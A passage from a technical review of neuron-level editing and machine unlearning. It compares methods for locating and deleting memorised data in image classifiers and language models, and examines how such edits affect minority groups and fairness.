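| SVHN (house numbers) | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects and animals) | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |

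Almost all of the memorised labels disappeared, and accuracy on new images stayed the same or improved. A CIFAR-10 network trained with ordinary dropout still gave 99.5% of the false labels. Removing memorisation also made the network misclassify some clean images, most of which were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original dataset. A network may have to memorise a rare but valid example to classify it correctly, so removing memorisation can affect some groups more than others.

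Increasing the fraction of shared units preserves some of these examples but also lets more memorisation into those units. In one set of CIFAR-10 tests, raising the fraction from 10% to 60% increased accuracy on clean images from 86.9% to 95.0%, but the proportion of false labels that remained rose from 2.8% to 6.9%. These tests removed all the memorised examples at once. Deleting a single image's reserved units could affect other images that use them.

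In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) apply the idea to language models. They first tested removal after ordinary training, using a small model trained on 100 children's stories repeated 128 times each and 20,000 stories that appeared once. Pruning units, or selecting them with integrated gradients, only partly removed the repeated stories, and pruning also made the model worse at predicting new stories. Random strings of tokens were easier to remove, probably because a model can memorise a natural story partly with the units it uses for language in general.

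Strict separation during training didn't work either. When only the reserved units learned from repeated stories and only the other units learned from the rest, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model did. Removing the reserved units made its predictions even worse, because the other units had come to depend on them.

In Memorization Sinks, the shared units learn from every text. They make up 70% of the feed-forward units in the small model. The other 30% are reserved, and each text activates a fixed 30% of these. Between repetitions of a story, training on other texts tends to overwrite its details in the shared units. The story's reserved units keep the details because they are inactive for most other texts. Deleting the reserved units after training should remove what the model has memorised.

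With the reserved units deleted, the small model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model. Its loss on the repeated stories rose from nearly zero to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them, so much of the memorisation could remain. If the model that had not memorised the stories has a loss of 1.5 per token, the edited model's loss is about 1.0, and it gives each token about 1.6 times the probability. Over a passage of 20 tokens, the edited model would be about 22,000 times as likely to produce the exact text, although that probability could still be tiny.

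Ghosal and colleagues also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a mixture of web text and stories. Deleting the reserved units closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones. The models predicted new stories at least as well as models that saw each story only once. The method requires developers to recognise repeated texts before training, so that each copy activates the same units. It still worked with mistakes in 10% of cases, but much less well with mistakes in 50%. The researchers did not test whether a determined attacker could still extract the stories.

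### Forgetting or hiding?

A model has forgotten data if its weights hold no more information about that data than if the model had been trained only on the rest. Key Space Detection and Neuron Adjust don't meet this standard, because anyone with the weights can run the original model. Scaling is also reversible. Zeroing a unit's weights destroys the information in them, but other units may store it too. Hakimi and colleagues state that their tests show the model reproduces a passage less, not that the information in it has been removed.

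Few of these methods have had a detailed comparison with a model trained without the data.

| Method | Comparison with a model trained without the data |
|---|---|
| Selective pruning | For two image classes, with published figures for retraining; none for language models |
| MANU | Heat maps of how much each layer retains |
| NeuMuter | Statistical comparison on TOFU |
| Neuron Adjust and Key Space Detection | None |
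| Output Vector Editing | None |
| Example-tied dropout | None |
| Memorization Sinks | Loss compared with models that saw no repeated stories, or saw each story once |

Even a close match covers only the prompts and measures the researchers chose. Measuring how quickly further training restores the data would be a harder test, but Pochinkov and Schoots left it out because of the cost. The TOFU comparison also uses facts a model learned in a short round of fine-tuning. Text repeated many times during a model's original training may be spread over more units and is probably harder to remove.

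## Checking that the right units were found

An edit can remove a behaviour even if the edited units never held it. One reason is that training can offset information without erasing it. Suppose one unit adds 2 to the score of the correct next digit in a private phone number. Training a second unit to subtract 2 would stop the model from giving the number, but the first unit would still hold the information.

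Another reason is that a behaviour can depend on units that don't store it. Yu and Ananiadou ruined Llama-7B's arithmetic by zeroing two units that are active on every text, but this doesn't mean the model stores its knowledge of arithmetic in those units.

### Choosing a control

The simplest control applies the same edit to an equal number of random units in the same layers. The layers should match because some are more sensitive than others. For example, *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) reports that zeroing units in the first layer damages a model's memory of all kinds of text.

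A single random set could be unusually harmless or harmful, so it is better to draw many. Das and Roy (2026), in *Where, What, and How to Forget*, calculate

p = (1 + n)/(1 + R)

where R is the number of random sets and n is the number whose effect is at least as large as that of the chosen units. If 3 of 99 random sets do as well as the chosen one, p is 0.04. With only nine random sets, p can't go below 0.1.

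Editing the chosen units may have more effect than editing random ones only because many random units are barely active. Units with large activations or weights are a stricter control. In the I-CAN experiments on Llama-3-8B, for example, zeroing the units with the largest weights lowered accuracy far more than zeroing random ones.

Neither control can show where a model stores information. For that, researchers need a model in which they chose the location themselves.

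### Planting a sentence in chosen units

Chang and colleagues built such a benchmark from 156 sentences about things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models' original training data predated 2021. For each sentence, they picked 1% of a model's feed-forward units at random and trained only those units' output vectors until the model had memorised the sentence. They then counted how many of these units each localisation method found.

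Two of the five methods come from research on making networks smaller. They learn a multiplier for each unit by minimising

loss on the sentence + λ × sum of the multipliers

The second term pushes each unit's multiplier towards 0 unless the unit is necessary for recalling the sentence. Of the two methods, Slimming allows any value between 0 and 1, while Hard Concrete favours values close to 0 or 1 because the final edit either keeps a unit or zeroes it.

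The table gives the percentage of planted units that each method found when it selected 1% of all units.

| Method | GPT-2 (124M) | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 49.5 | 29.7 | 34.3 | 36.8 |
| Slimming | 48.1 | 19.3 | 37.0 | 39.9 |
| Zeroing each unit | 24.9 | 4.1 | 10.6 | Not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 20.5 | 4.3 | 11.6 | 12.8 |
| Activation times length of output vector | 3.0 | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.9 |
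| Random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Every method beat chance. In GPT-2 XL, the researchers had trained 1% of the units, or about 3,070. Hard Concrete found about 910 of these (29.7%), while a random choice would find about 31. Each method selected as many units as the researchers had trained, so 70.3% of the units Hard Concrete selected were wrong.

Integrated gradients, the score used in many of the bias edits and in DEPN, found at most about a fifth of the planted units, except when the researchers planted the sentence in only 0.1% of units. It did better then, finding between 13.8% and 53.5% of them. Units responsible for a stereotype may be easier or harder to find than units responsible for a memorised sentence. The benchmark may also be too strict, because it counts every unit that training was allowed to change, including any that hardly changed.

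### Deleting text that a model memorised naturally

Text that a model memorised during its original training may be stored differently from a planted sentence. Chang and colleagues' second benchmark therefore uses 505 memorised passages for each of the two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL, including poems, quotations and software licences. For the Pythia models, a passage qualified if the model, given the first 32 tokens, could reproduce the next 48 almost exactly.

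Since nobody knows where these passages are stored, the researchers zeroed the units that each method selected and measured how much of each passage the model could still reproduce. They also measured the effect on the other memorised passages and on the model's predictions for ordinary text. They argue that zeroing is a better test of localisation than training, which can succeed by changing the wrong units.

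Hard Concrete selected 0.5% of the units in Pythia-6.9B, roughly 2,500, and zeroing them made the model forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage. However, all five methods struggled to erase a passage without damaging the model's memory of others, so the selected units were not specific to the target. An editor who tested only the target passage and the model's general ability could miss this damage.

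The two benchmarks ranked the five methods in the same order, which makes it less likely that the first set of results merely reflects how the researchers planted the sentences.

### LACUNA

Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, used planted information to test complete unlearning methods. Like example-tied dropout, their testbed, released in July 2026, fixes where information goes before the model trains on it. The researchers continued the training of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with 1,200 profiles of invented people. The profiles include email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers. The procedure has four steps:

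1. Divide the profiles into six groups and give each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap. The eligible weights are all those outside the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two transformer layers.
2. When a training text comes from a profile, update only the weights of that profile's group. Ordinary text updates all the weights.
3. Fine-tune the last two layers so that the model answers questions about the profiles.
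4. Use three groups as the forget set and three as the retain set, keeping only details that the model can reproduce.

With 1% or 2% of the weights per group, the models did not memorise the profiles well enough to be useful.

To measure precision, the researchers scored every weight by how unlearning changed it. Precision is the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. A method that changes weights indiscriminately gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1. They tried several ways of scoring the changes and reported each method's best result.

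They tested three existing methods. AlphaEdit changes feed-forward weights in layers that earlier research had linked to factual knowledge. MemFlex uses gradients to choose parts of the model where the forget and retain sets differ. SimNPO trains the model to give the forgotten answers a lower probability, without trying to localise them. For comparison, they also tested OracleGrad, which is given the weights that belong to the forget groups and trains only those.

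The table shows results for email addresses in the smaller model. The middle columns give the percentage of answer tokens that the model still got right.

| Method | Precision | Forget set (%) | Retain set (%) | Change on easy science questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 0.500 | 63.2 | 58.8 | 0 |
| MemFlex | 0.500 | 36.8 | 98.0 | −6 |
| SimNPO | 0.515 | 17.7 | 100.0 | −18 |
| OracleGrad | 0.915 | 1.6 | 100.0 | +2 |

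For all four kinds of detail and both models, the existing methods were barely more precise than chance, with scores between 0.500 and 0.516. A method can do well on output tests without changing the right weights. For birth cities in the smaller model, MemFlex removed every correct token on the forget set and kept every one on the retain set, but its precision was 0.501.

Further training revealed a difference that did not show up in these tests. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the edited models on other personal data, then tried 200 times to get them to reveal the forgotten details. They recovered many email addresses from models edited with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO and the fewest with OracleGrad. But for phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack as well as OracleGrad did. Precise editing therefore seems to help erase information, but an imprecise method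 can sometimes resist the same attack.

OracleGrad also did much less damage to general ability than SimNPO. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered it by at most 1.5. But the two methods use different training objectives. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights with OracleGrad's objective would show how much of the advantage comes from knowing which weights to train.

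LACUNA is also poorly suited to testing edits that zero whole units. Its forget groups take up a random 15% of the eligible weights, scattered across all units, so zeroing any set of whole units would give a precision of about 0.5. LACUNA also tried assigning whole attention heads and feed-forward units to the groups, and the models memorised the profiles about equally well. A testbed built that way would test neuron editing more fairly.

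### Does knowing the location help?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues questioned the value of localisation. They studied causal tracing, which corrupts a prompt and then looks for the parts of a model whose original activations restore the right answer. According to Chang and colleagues' summary of the result, how well an edit works is not correlated with where such a method locates the fact.

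Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, asked the same question about unlearning. They trained two models to forget 10% of TOFU's invented authors, changing only the output vectors of the 10% of feed-forward units that a localisation method ranked highest. They then repeated the training with randomly chosen units.

Comparing methods at a single point can be misleading, since one may forget more and another retain more. Lee and colleagues therefore mixed the weights of the edited and original models in 21 proportions and calculated two summary measures, for which higher is better. The trade-off score combines forgetting and retention over all the mixtures. The other measure is forget quality at the point where general performance has fallen to 95% of its original level. Forget quality measures how closely the model resembles one trained without the forget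 set. It appears to be the logarithm of TOFU's p-value, so 0 is ideal.

| Units trained | Llama-3.1-8B: trade-off | Forget quality | OLMo-2-7B: trade-off | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activation times length of output vector | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |

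Random units did best on every measure. WAGLE scores weights by their effect on forgetting and penalises effects on retention. In two further tests on Llama, it had a slightly better trade-off score than random units but lower forget quality.

This could mean that the localisation methods chose the wrong units. The activation score was the weakest method on Chang and colleagues' benchmark of planted sentences, and Lee and colleagues did not test Hard Concrete or Slimming. Lee and colleagues addressed this by planting the forget set themselves. They first trained a model on the retain set alone, then trained the output vectors of a random 10% of its units on the forget set. They then applied unlearning either to those units or to the same number of other units.

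Knowing the true location made no clear difference. Across four training objectives, two models and two measures, the true location did better in nine comparisons and the wrong location in seven. None of the differences was statistically significant (smallest p = 0.31).

This result is surprising because restoring the true location's weights from before the planting would always be a perfect solution. Training may never reach that solution, because the objectives depend only on the model's answers or, in one case, on the activations in a single layer. Lee and colleagues also trained each layer's feed-forward output to match that of the model without the forget set. On Llama, the wrong units could reproduce those outputs about as well as the right ones.

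However, neither location came close to real unlearning. The best average forget quality was −8.56 (a p-value below 0.001), so the edited model was still easy to distinguish from one trained without the forget set. The experiment shows that knowing the location helps current training methods little, but it might help a better method more. Five runs per condition may also have been too few to detect a small advantage.

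### Evidence that location matters

Das and Roy reached a more favourable conclusion in November 2026. Their method, LOCUS, targets parts of the model much larger than single units, namely weight matrices in attention and feed-forward blocks. LOCUS uses WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone develop biological, chemical or cyber weapons. It pairs each dangerous question with a harmless one on the same topic and swaps a part's activations between the two. A part scores highly if the harmless activations weaken the model's preference for the right answer to the dangerous question and the reverse swap has the opposite effect.

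LOCUS then removes directions associated with the dangerous questions from the selected matrices and trains a small share of their weights to forget. On Qwen3-8B, it lowered average accuracy on WMDP from 62.1% to 38.9% and kept 95.8% of general performance.

Das and Roy tested the localisation by applying the same edit to randomly chosen sets of the same number of parts, across three models and three kinds of dangerous knowledge. Editing the localised parts generally lowered accuracy on the WMDP benchmark much more than editing random ones when the edit covered a small or moderate number of parts. With larger edits, this advantage shrank in several cases.

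If only some parts of a model matter, we would expect localisation's relative advantage over random selection to shrink as more parts are edited. Suppose 20 of a model's 100 parts matter, and a perfect localisation method ranks those 20 first. If an editor selects five parts, all five matter, whereas a random selection of five would include one that matters on average. If the editor selects 60, the localised set contains all 20, but a random set would contain 12 on average.

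The random sets matched the localised ones in number but apparently not in layer or type of matrix, which could explain some of the advantage. The comparison also measured only accuracy on WMDP, so the localised parts could be important for answering any question. Another experiment by Das and Roy addresses this second concern. When they replaced the localised parts with a non-specific selection, forgetting reduced general performance considerably more in all three models.

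### Do these results conflict?

Part of the disagreement comes from differences in how the units are edited. Zeroing a unit can only remove what it contributes, so the choice of unit matters a lot. This fits the earlier bias experiments, in which zeroing random units had almost no effect. Training, by contrast, can change a unit so that it counteracts information stored elsewhere. Lee and colleagues let training change 10% of the units, or 5% in one additional test, which gives it many ways to do this. LOCUS combines training with the direct removal of directions, and its advantage was clearest when the edits were small.

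The studies also use different measures of success. Lee and colleagues examined forgetting and retention but did not test whether the forgotten answers return after more training, which is where OracleGrad had its advantage for email addresses. In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) found further evidence that output tests can miss such a difference. They identified vectors that encode particular concepts in two language models. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed the knowledge while the model was running. Directly removing the vectors erased the associated knowledge and made the models less vulnerable to adversarial prompts.

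The results still conflict on whether localisation preserves other abilities. LOCUS lost more general performance without it, while Lee and colleagues found no benefit even from using the true location. Torkzadehmahani et al. (2025), in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, also support localisation. Their method selects critical parameters and fine-tunes only those on the retain set, and they report that it balances unlearning and accuracy better than earlier methods. But beating other localisation methods is weaker evidence than beating random parameters, since random units beat all three methods in Lee and colleagues' main comparison.

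A more decisive experiment would plant information in whole units, apply the same small edit to either those units or random ones in the same layers, and then measure general ability and how quickly the information returns. The case for careful localisation is currently strongest for edits that set units to zero. An edit that trains its chosen units should be compared with the same training on random units before its success counts as evidence for the localisation method.

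### Units that also serve the retain set

Finding units that matter for the forget set is not enough if they also matter for the retain set. In *CLUE*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) try to separate units that matter only for the forget set from those that matter for both. They find one circuit (a network of connected components) for each set, then describe each circuit as a set of logical conditions. They call the components "neurons", but a component can be as large as a whole feed-forward block.

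Suppose the behaviour to be forgotten needs both neurons A and B, and the behaviour to be retained needs both B and C. Removing A is enough to stop the unwanted behaviour, so the editor can keep B even though both behaviours use it. If instead either A or B alone can produce the unwanted behaviour, the editor has to disable both, but the retained behaviour still needs B. CLUE would then classify A as a forget neuron and B as a conflict neuron. It uses a standard logic solver to classify all the components with as few conflicts as possible.

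CLUE trains the forget neurons solely to forget. It then trains the conflict neurons on both the forget set and the retain set, and leaves everything else unchanged.

Chen and colleagues found that most of the components CLUE edited were shared. With WMDP's cybersecurity questions as the forget set and each of four retain sets in turn, forget neurons made up 3.7% to 15.7% of the total, and conflict neurons, which are the shared ones, made up 32.3% to 44.2%. The components are large, so this doesn't show that single units are shared to the same extent.

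The distinction helped protect performance on the retain set. When that set was a task of classifying reviews as positive or negative, accuracy was 91.0% after CLUE and 77.1% after WAGLE. Training the whole model in the second stage, instead of just the conflict neurons, lowered CLUE's accuracy by 26.4 points. The share of conflict neurons fell from 44.2% to 28.0% after unlearning, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the two circuits had become more separate.

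CLUE did not protect abilities outside the retain set. Average accuracy on unrelated tasks fell from 62.4% to 38.8%, about the same as with WAGLE (38.4%). CLUE also changed 58% of the model's parameters, and the main comparisons don't include an equally large random selection of parameters.

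## Side effects on other groups in classifiers

CLUE protected the tasks in its retain set but damaged others. An edit can also do uneven damage within a single task, harming one group of examples and barely affecting the rest. The clearest evidence for this in classifiers comes from experiments on Waterbirds, which suggest that a few channels matter far more for classifying minority images than majority ones.

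### Channels that minority images depend on

You et al. ranked the channels of a ResNet-50 by the size of their weights and, separately, by the size of the loss gradient for those weights. They zeroed the top one, two or three channels and measured accuracy on the training images. With the gradient ranking, accuracy shifted by at most 2.15 percentage points in the majority groups and by up to 11.96 points in one minority group, landbirds on water, which is equivalent to 22 of its 184 images.

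The gradient results come from a separate edit for each group. The researchers calculated a gradient for each group, zeroed the channels that ranked highest for that group, and measured accuracy on that group alone. Finding side effects requires zeroing the same channels for every group. Ranking by weight size selects the same channels each time because it doesn't depend on the images. The table gives the size of the change in accuracy under that ranking, in percentage points, first on training images and then on test images.

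| Channels zeroed | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 / 0.93 | 4.90 / 0.89 | 3.57 / 1.25 | 0.38 / 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.57 / 1.51 | 3.07 / 2.48 | 7.15 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.94 / 1.77 | 1.63 / 2.17 | 10.72 / 0.31 | 0.28 / 0.16 |

Zeroing five channels changed training accuracy on landbirds over water by 20.72 points, while test accuracy stayed fairly stable with up to three channels zeroed. You and colleagues interpret the difference as a sign of "spurious memorisation". They think the network classifies most images by the background and memorises the exceptions in a few channels, so zeroing those channels affects the memorised images but not new ones. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mechanism, in which memorising the exceptions can bring the training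 loss to zero, so nothing in training pushes the network to learn anything better than the spurious feature.

The figures in the table are absolute changes, so they don't show whether accuracy rose or fell. The paper's supplement gives signed values for two related tests, in which the researchers replaced the chosen channels' weights with small random numbers or added random noise to them. Accuracy on both minority groups fell in all 12 versions of these tests. In the majority groups, it fell in 17 of 24 cases and rose in the other seven. Replacing weights with numbers close to zero is almost the same as zeroing them, so zeroing probably lowered minority accuracy too. The supplement doesn't give the direction of the changes on test images.

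Adding noise usually had a smaller effect. It changed accuracy by less than one point in every group when channels were chosen by gradient, but lowered accuracy on waterbirds over land by up to 9.13 points when channels were chosen by weight size.

The researchers also zeroed the top channels within one layer at a time. Minority groups again shifted more, and the influential channels were spread over several early layers. An edit to the last hidden layer, such as NeuronTune's, would leave most of these channels unchanged. *The Silent Majority*, a set of slides by You, Dai and colleagues on the same project, describes a further test that returned one layer at a time to its weights from 5 to 40 epochs earlier (an epoch is one pass through the training data). More layers were sensitive to this for the minority groups than for the majority groups.

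The slides also include a control in which the researchers zeroed between 0.01% and 3% of the network's other channels. They report almost no change in any group, but the figures are identical in all nine rows of the table. The change for landbirds on water is 0.0039%, which is smaller than the 0.54% that a single image in that group represents. Someone should repeat this control before relying on it.

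### Memorised or just difficult?

On CelebA, zeroing the top channel produced absolute changes in training accuracy of 10.24 points for blond men, 4.85 for blond women, 2.64 for non-blond women and 0.26 for non-blond men. The changes were larger for groups that an ordinary network classifies less accurately. According to the slides, such a network correctly classifies 37.0% of blond men, 85.9% of blond women, 97.8% of non-blond women and 99.9% of non-blond men.

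This pattern suggests a simpler explanation than memorisation. Difficult images lie close to the decision boundary, so damage to any important channel changes more of the network's predictions for them. Suppose a network predicts "waterbird" for scores above 0, and gives 2.5 to a waterbird on water and 0.1 to a waterbird on land. An edit that lowers both scores by 0.3 makes only the second prediction wrong.

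The stable test accuracy counts against this explanation, because new minority images should be at least as close to the boundary as training images. But new errors and corrections could have cancelled each other out. The network also hadn't memorised the minority images very well, since it correctly classified only 88 of the 184 training images of landbirds on water. A list of the individual predictions that changed would help distinguish the two explanations.

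Under either explanation, an editor who chooses units by weight size or gradient may pick the ones that minority images depend on most, and average accuracy will not show it. The 10.72-point shift for waterbirds on land reflects a change in only six images, or 0.13% of the training set. Average accuracy can even improve. When You and colleagues replaced the weights of the two largest channels, training accuracy fell by 2.84 points for landbirds on water and 3.38 for waterbirds on land, but rose by 0.90 and 0.10 in the majority groups. Average accuracy, weighted by group size, therefore rose by about half a point.

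The harm to new images was small in these experiments, at most 2.48 points in any group. Example-tied dropout also harmed mainly atypical training images.

### A training method built on the finding

You and colleagues also tried to stop the network from relying on these channels. After 40 epochs of ordinary training, they made a copy of the network with the top 0.01% of channels zeroed, which is about three channels in a ResNet-50. They then trained the original for 20 more epochs so that its features were similar to the copy's when the two received different crops or rotations of the same image, and different when they received different images. A second loss term kept the predictions accurate. They chose new channels to zero at the start of each epoch. The final network keeps all its channels, so this is a training method rather than an edit.

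The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent, averaged over ten runs.

| Network and dataset | Ordinary training | Channels chosen by gradient | Channels chosen by weight size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Waterbirds | 64.0 | 77.3 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, CelebA | 47.0 | 57.8 | 55.6 |
| Vision transformer, Waterbirds | 52.7 | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| Vision transformer, CelebA | 47.2 | 56.7 | 52.8 |

The gains are consistent but smaller than those from retraining the last layer, and the paper gives no average accuracies, so the effect on the majority groups is unknown. Much of the improvement may also be unrelated to the channels, since on Waterbirds, replacing the usual cross-entropy loss with squared error accounted for more than half of the ResNet-50's gain. Zeroing randomly chosen channels in a copy of the network would show how much the choice of channels contributes. The results also depend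 on the settings, and worst-group accuracy fell to 0.04% with 10% of channels chosen by gradient.

### Trading average accuracy for worst-group accuracy

Edits that raise worst-group accuracy usually lower average accuracy, because the network loses evidence that helped it classify the majority groups. For example, if minority groups make up 5% of 10,000 images and their accuracy rises by 20 points, the network classifies 100 more of their images correctly. If average accuracy still falls from 97% to 94%, the network must classify 400 fewer majority-group images correctly, a loss of about 4.2 points for those groups.

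When the worst group is tiny, other groups lose more correct answers for each one it gains. On CelebA, the version of NeuronTune retrained on validation data raised worst-group accuracy by 40.1 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 5.3. The test set has 19,962 photographs, including 180 of blond men. If blond men were the worst group before the edit, they gained at least 72 correct answers, and the other groups lost at least 1,130 in total. The edit may still be worthwhile, since the original network was wrong about more than half of the blond men, but the size of the loss isn't obvious from the two percentages.

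Average accuracy also depends on each group's share of the images. Suppose an edit lowers majority accuracy from 97% to 93% and raises minority accuracy from 60% to 90%. If minority groups make up 5% of the images, the average falls from 95.2% to 92.9%. If they make up half, it rises from 78.5% to 91.5%.

Minority groups make up half of the Waterbirds test images, which probably explains why some papers report gains in both worst-group and average accuracy. In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025), LfF, a method that gives more weight to examples that a deliberately biased network gets wrong, raised worst-group accuracy from 64.9% to 79.1% and average accuracy from 90.7% to 91.9%. The average might have fallen if it had been weighted by each group's share of the training data.

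Some edits may avoid this tradeoff when they are weak. When Hakemi and colleagues applied their single-weight edit to MetaShift, average accuracy and the accuracy of both classes rose until the edit rate reached about 1%. At very high rates, a different group had the lowest accuracy, and eventually the classifier stopped working.

### Who loses, and who goes unmeasured

The gap between groups can shrink without the disadvantaged group gaining. In *Group-robust Machine Unlearning*, De Min, Roy and colleagues (2025) trained networks to estimate age on FairFace, a set of photographs labelled by age and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training with group DRO, which gives more weight to groups with high error. Group DRO cut their measure of unequal error rates from 9.2 to 2.3, but overall accuracy fell from 56.5% to 51.4%. Accuracy on Black people in their twenties also fell, from 58.7% to 57.4%,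 so at least part of the gap closed because other people's results got worse.

The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) removed whole layers from Whisper, a speech recognition model. Removing two layers lowered the overall word error rate from 21.6% to 21.1%, but raised it by about 3% in relative terms for Black speakers, whose original rate of 27.2% was already the highest of seven ethnic groups. Removing eight layers widened the gap between speakers of low socioeconomic status and affluent speakers from 5.9 to 7.2 points but lowered the ratio of their error rates from 1.36 to 1.24, so inequality increased by one measure and decreased by the other.

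Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone has labelled. On CelebA, researchers usually group people by hair colour and gender, so an edit could lower accuracy for older blond women without changing the reported figure. Labelling more attributes would help only up to a point, because smaller groups give less precise accuracy figures. If 18 of the 180 blond men in the test set were old, misclassifying one more photograph would lower accuracy for that group by 5.6 points.

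The worst group can also differ between training runs. The ResNet-50 in You et al. did worst on landbirds over water, but their slides list another result in which that group scored 77.7% and waterbirds on land scored 38.4%. Anyone editing a network therefore has to measure every group again for each network.

### When deletion requests come from one group

Unlearning adds another way to harm a group, because the people who ask for deletion may not be typical of the training data. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) point out in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* that researchers often test unlearning on random samples, although real requests will depend on people's interests and social circles. For example, a guild of authors might vote to withdraw all its members' books. De Min and colleagues cite evidence that wealthier and better-educated people are more likely to request deletion.

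Early studies of this problem tested small models, using methods that don't edit individual units. *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) compared full retraining with two other ways of removing training data, using datasets about income, bank customers and reoffending. SISA divides the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines their votes, so a deletion requires retraining only the affected models. AmnesiacML records how each training batch changes the weights, then subtracts the changes made by batches that contained deleted data.

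Deleting up to 20% of the data at random had no clear effect on fairness. The researchers then deleted half of the data from either the advantaged or the disadvantaged group. Fairness changed little with retraining, and AmnesiacML's results were similar. On one measure, the ratio between the groups' rates of favourable predictions, SISA did best in nine of ten cases if it put the data of people likely to request deletion in the same shards, which requires a developer to predict who those people are.

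In *Fair Machine Unlearning*, Oesterling, Ma and colleagues (2024) found SISA less reliable. In their tests of logistic regression with random deletions, its results varied a lot and were sometimes less fair than those of retraining. They used a different measure, the average gap between racial groups in true and false positive rates, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Oesterling and colleagues' own method adds a penalty for unequal predictions to the training loss and approximates retraining with a single update. When they deleted data only from the minority or only from the majority, this method kept the gap between the groups smaller than unlearning methods without the penalty did. Full retraining with the same penalty had a similar effect, so the benefit comes mainly from the penalty. On Adult, a dataset for predicting income, the other methods made the model fairer when minority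 data was deleted. Oesterling and colleagues suggest that the deleted people may have been outliers. But the minority is only 10% of that dataset, and deleting nearly all of it badly damaged the model, so a smaller gap there is not necessarily an improvement.

They also warn of a feedback loop in which deletions make a model worse for a group, leading more of its members to request deletion. The effect of deletion may also depend on whether the group was already disadvantaged. *Enabling Group Fairness in Graph Unlearning via Bi-level Debiasing* (2025) reports that deleting data from a disadvantaged group caused more bias and a larger loss of accuracy than deleting the same share from an advantaged group.

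### Group-robust unlearning

De Min and colleagues tested newer methods on image classifiers. They deleted half of the training images from one group in each dataset: blond men in CelebA, waterbirds on land in Waterbirds, and Black people in their twenties in FairFace. The table gives test accuracy on that group in per cent, with overall accuracy in brackets. "Reweighted" means the researchers sampled the group's remaining images more often to restore its original share of the training data.

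| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 40.6 (95.9) | 56.6 (87.7) | 71.2 (57.2) |
| Retrained | 34.4 (95.9) | 49.4 (86.5) | 58.7 (56.5) |
| Retrained, reweighted | 41.3 (95.8) | 51.6 (87.2) | 69.6 (56.7) |
| SalUn | 30.6 (95.8) | 39.3 (81.8) | 60.3 (55.9) |
| SalUn, reweighted | 41.1 (95.8) | 39.0 (81.1) | 63.7 (54.8) |
| SCRUB | 35.9 (95.9) | 41.7 (86.9) | 61.3 (56.7) |
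| SCRUB, reweighted | 43.0 (96.0) | 44.3 (87.0) | 70.2 (57.2) |
| MIU, reweighted | 41.3 (96.0) | 53.7 (85.8) | 70.3 (57.1) |

Some of the harm comes from the deletion itself, since even full retraining lowered the group's accuracy by between 6.2 and 12.5 points. This drop did not show up in overall accuracy on CelebA. Small groups are also more vulnerable. When the researchers deleted 90% of the images of blond men and 90% of those of non-blond women, accuracy fell by about 20 points for blond men but only slightly for non-blond women, who had made up 44% of the data.

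The unlearning method can add further harm. SalUn is the closest of these methods to neuron editing, because it uses gradients on the forget set to select half of the network's weights and trains those weights with random labels. On Waterbirds, the group scored 10.1 points lower after SalUn than in the retrained network. It scored 7.7 points lower after SCRUB, which trains the whole network to differ from the original on the forget set.

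Reweighting recovered most of the loss on CelebA and FairFace but helped less on Waterbirds. Deleting half of the 56 waterbirds on land leaves 28, and the researchers think the network overfits when it sees those few images twice as often. Their method, MIU, trains the network so that its features for the forget set carry less information about the group. Across their measures, MIU matched the reweighted, retrained network at least as well as any other method they tested, but it needs a group label for every image.

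Making a model forget one group can also harm or help another. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning*, Haruna, Dauda and colleagues (2026) tried to make CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, forget young women. CLIP chose among four captions: young man, young woman, old man and old woman. Zeroing the representation of the "young woman" caption raised accuracy on old women by 71.19 points in one version of CLIP, because the model had labelled most of them as young women. Accuracy on men barely changed.

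Another method removed a direction associated with young women from the image representations. It lowered accuracy by 29.86 points for young men and 34.45 for old men, yet accuracy on young women was still 64.3%. It nevertheless scored better on the researchers' redistribution measure, at 21.47 compared with 24.03, where lower is better. Like You and colleagues' measure, this one averages absolute changes, so a large gain for old women worsens the score just as a loss would.

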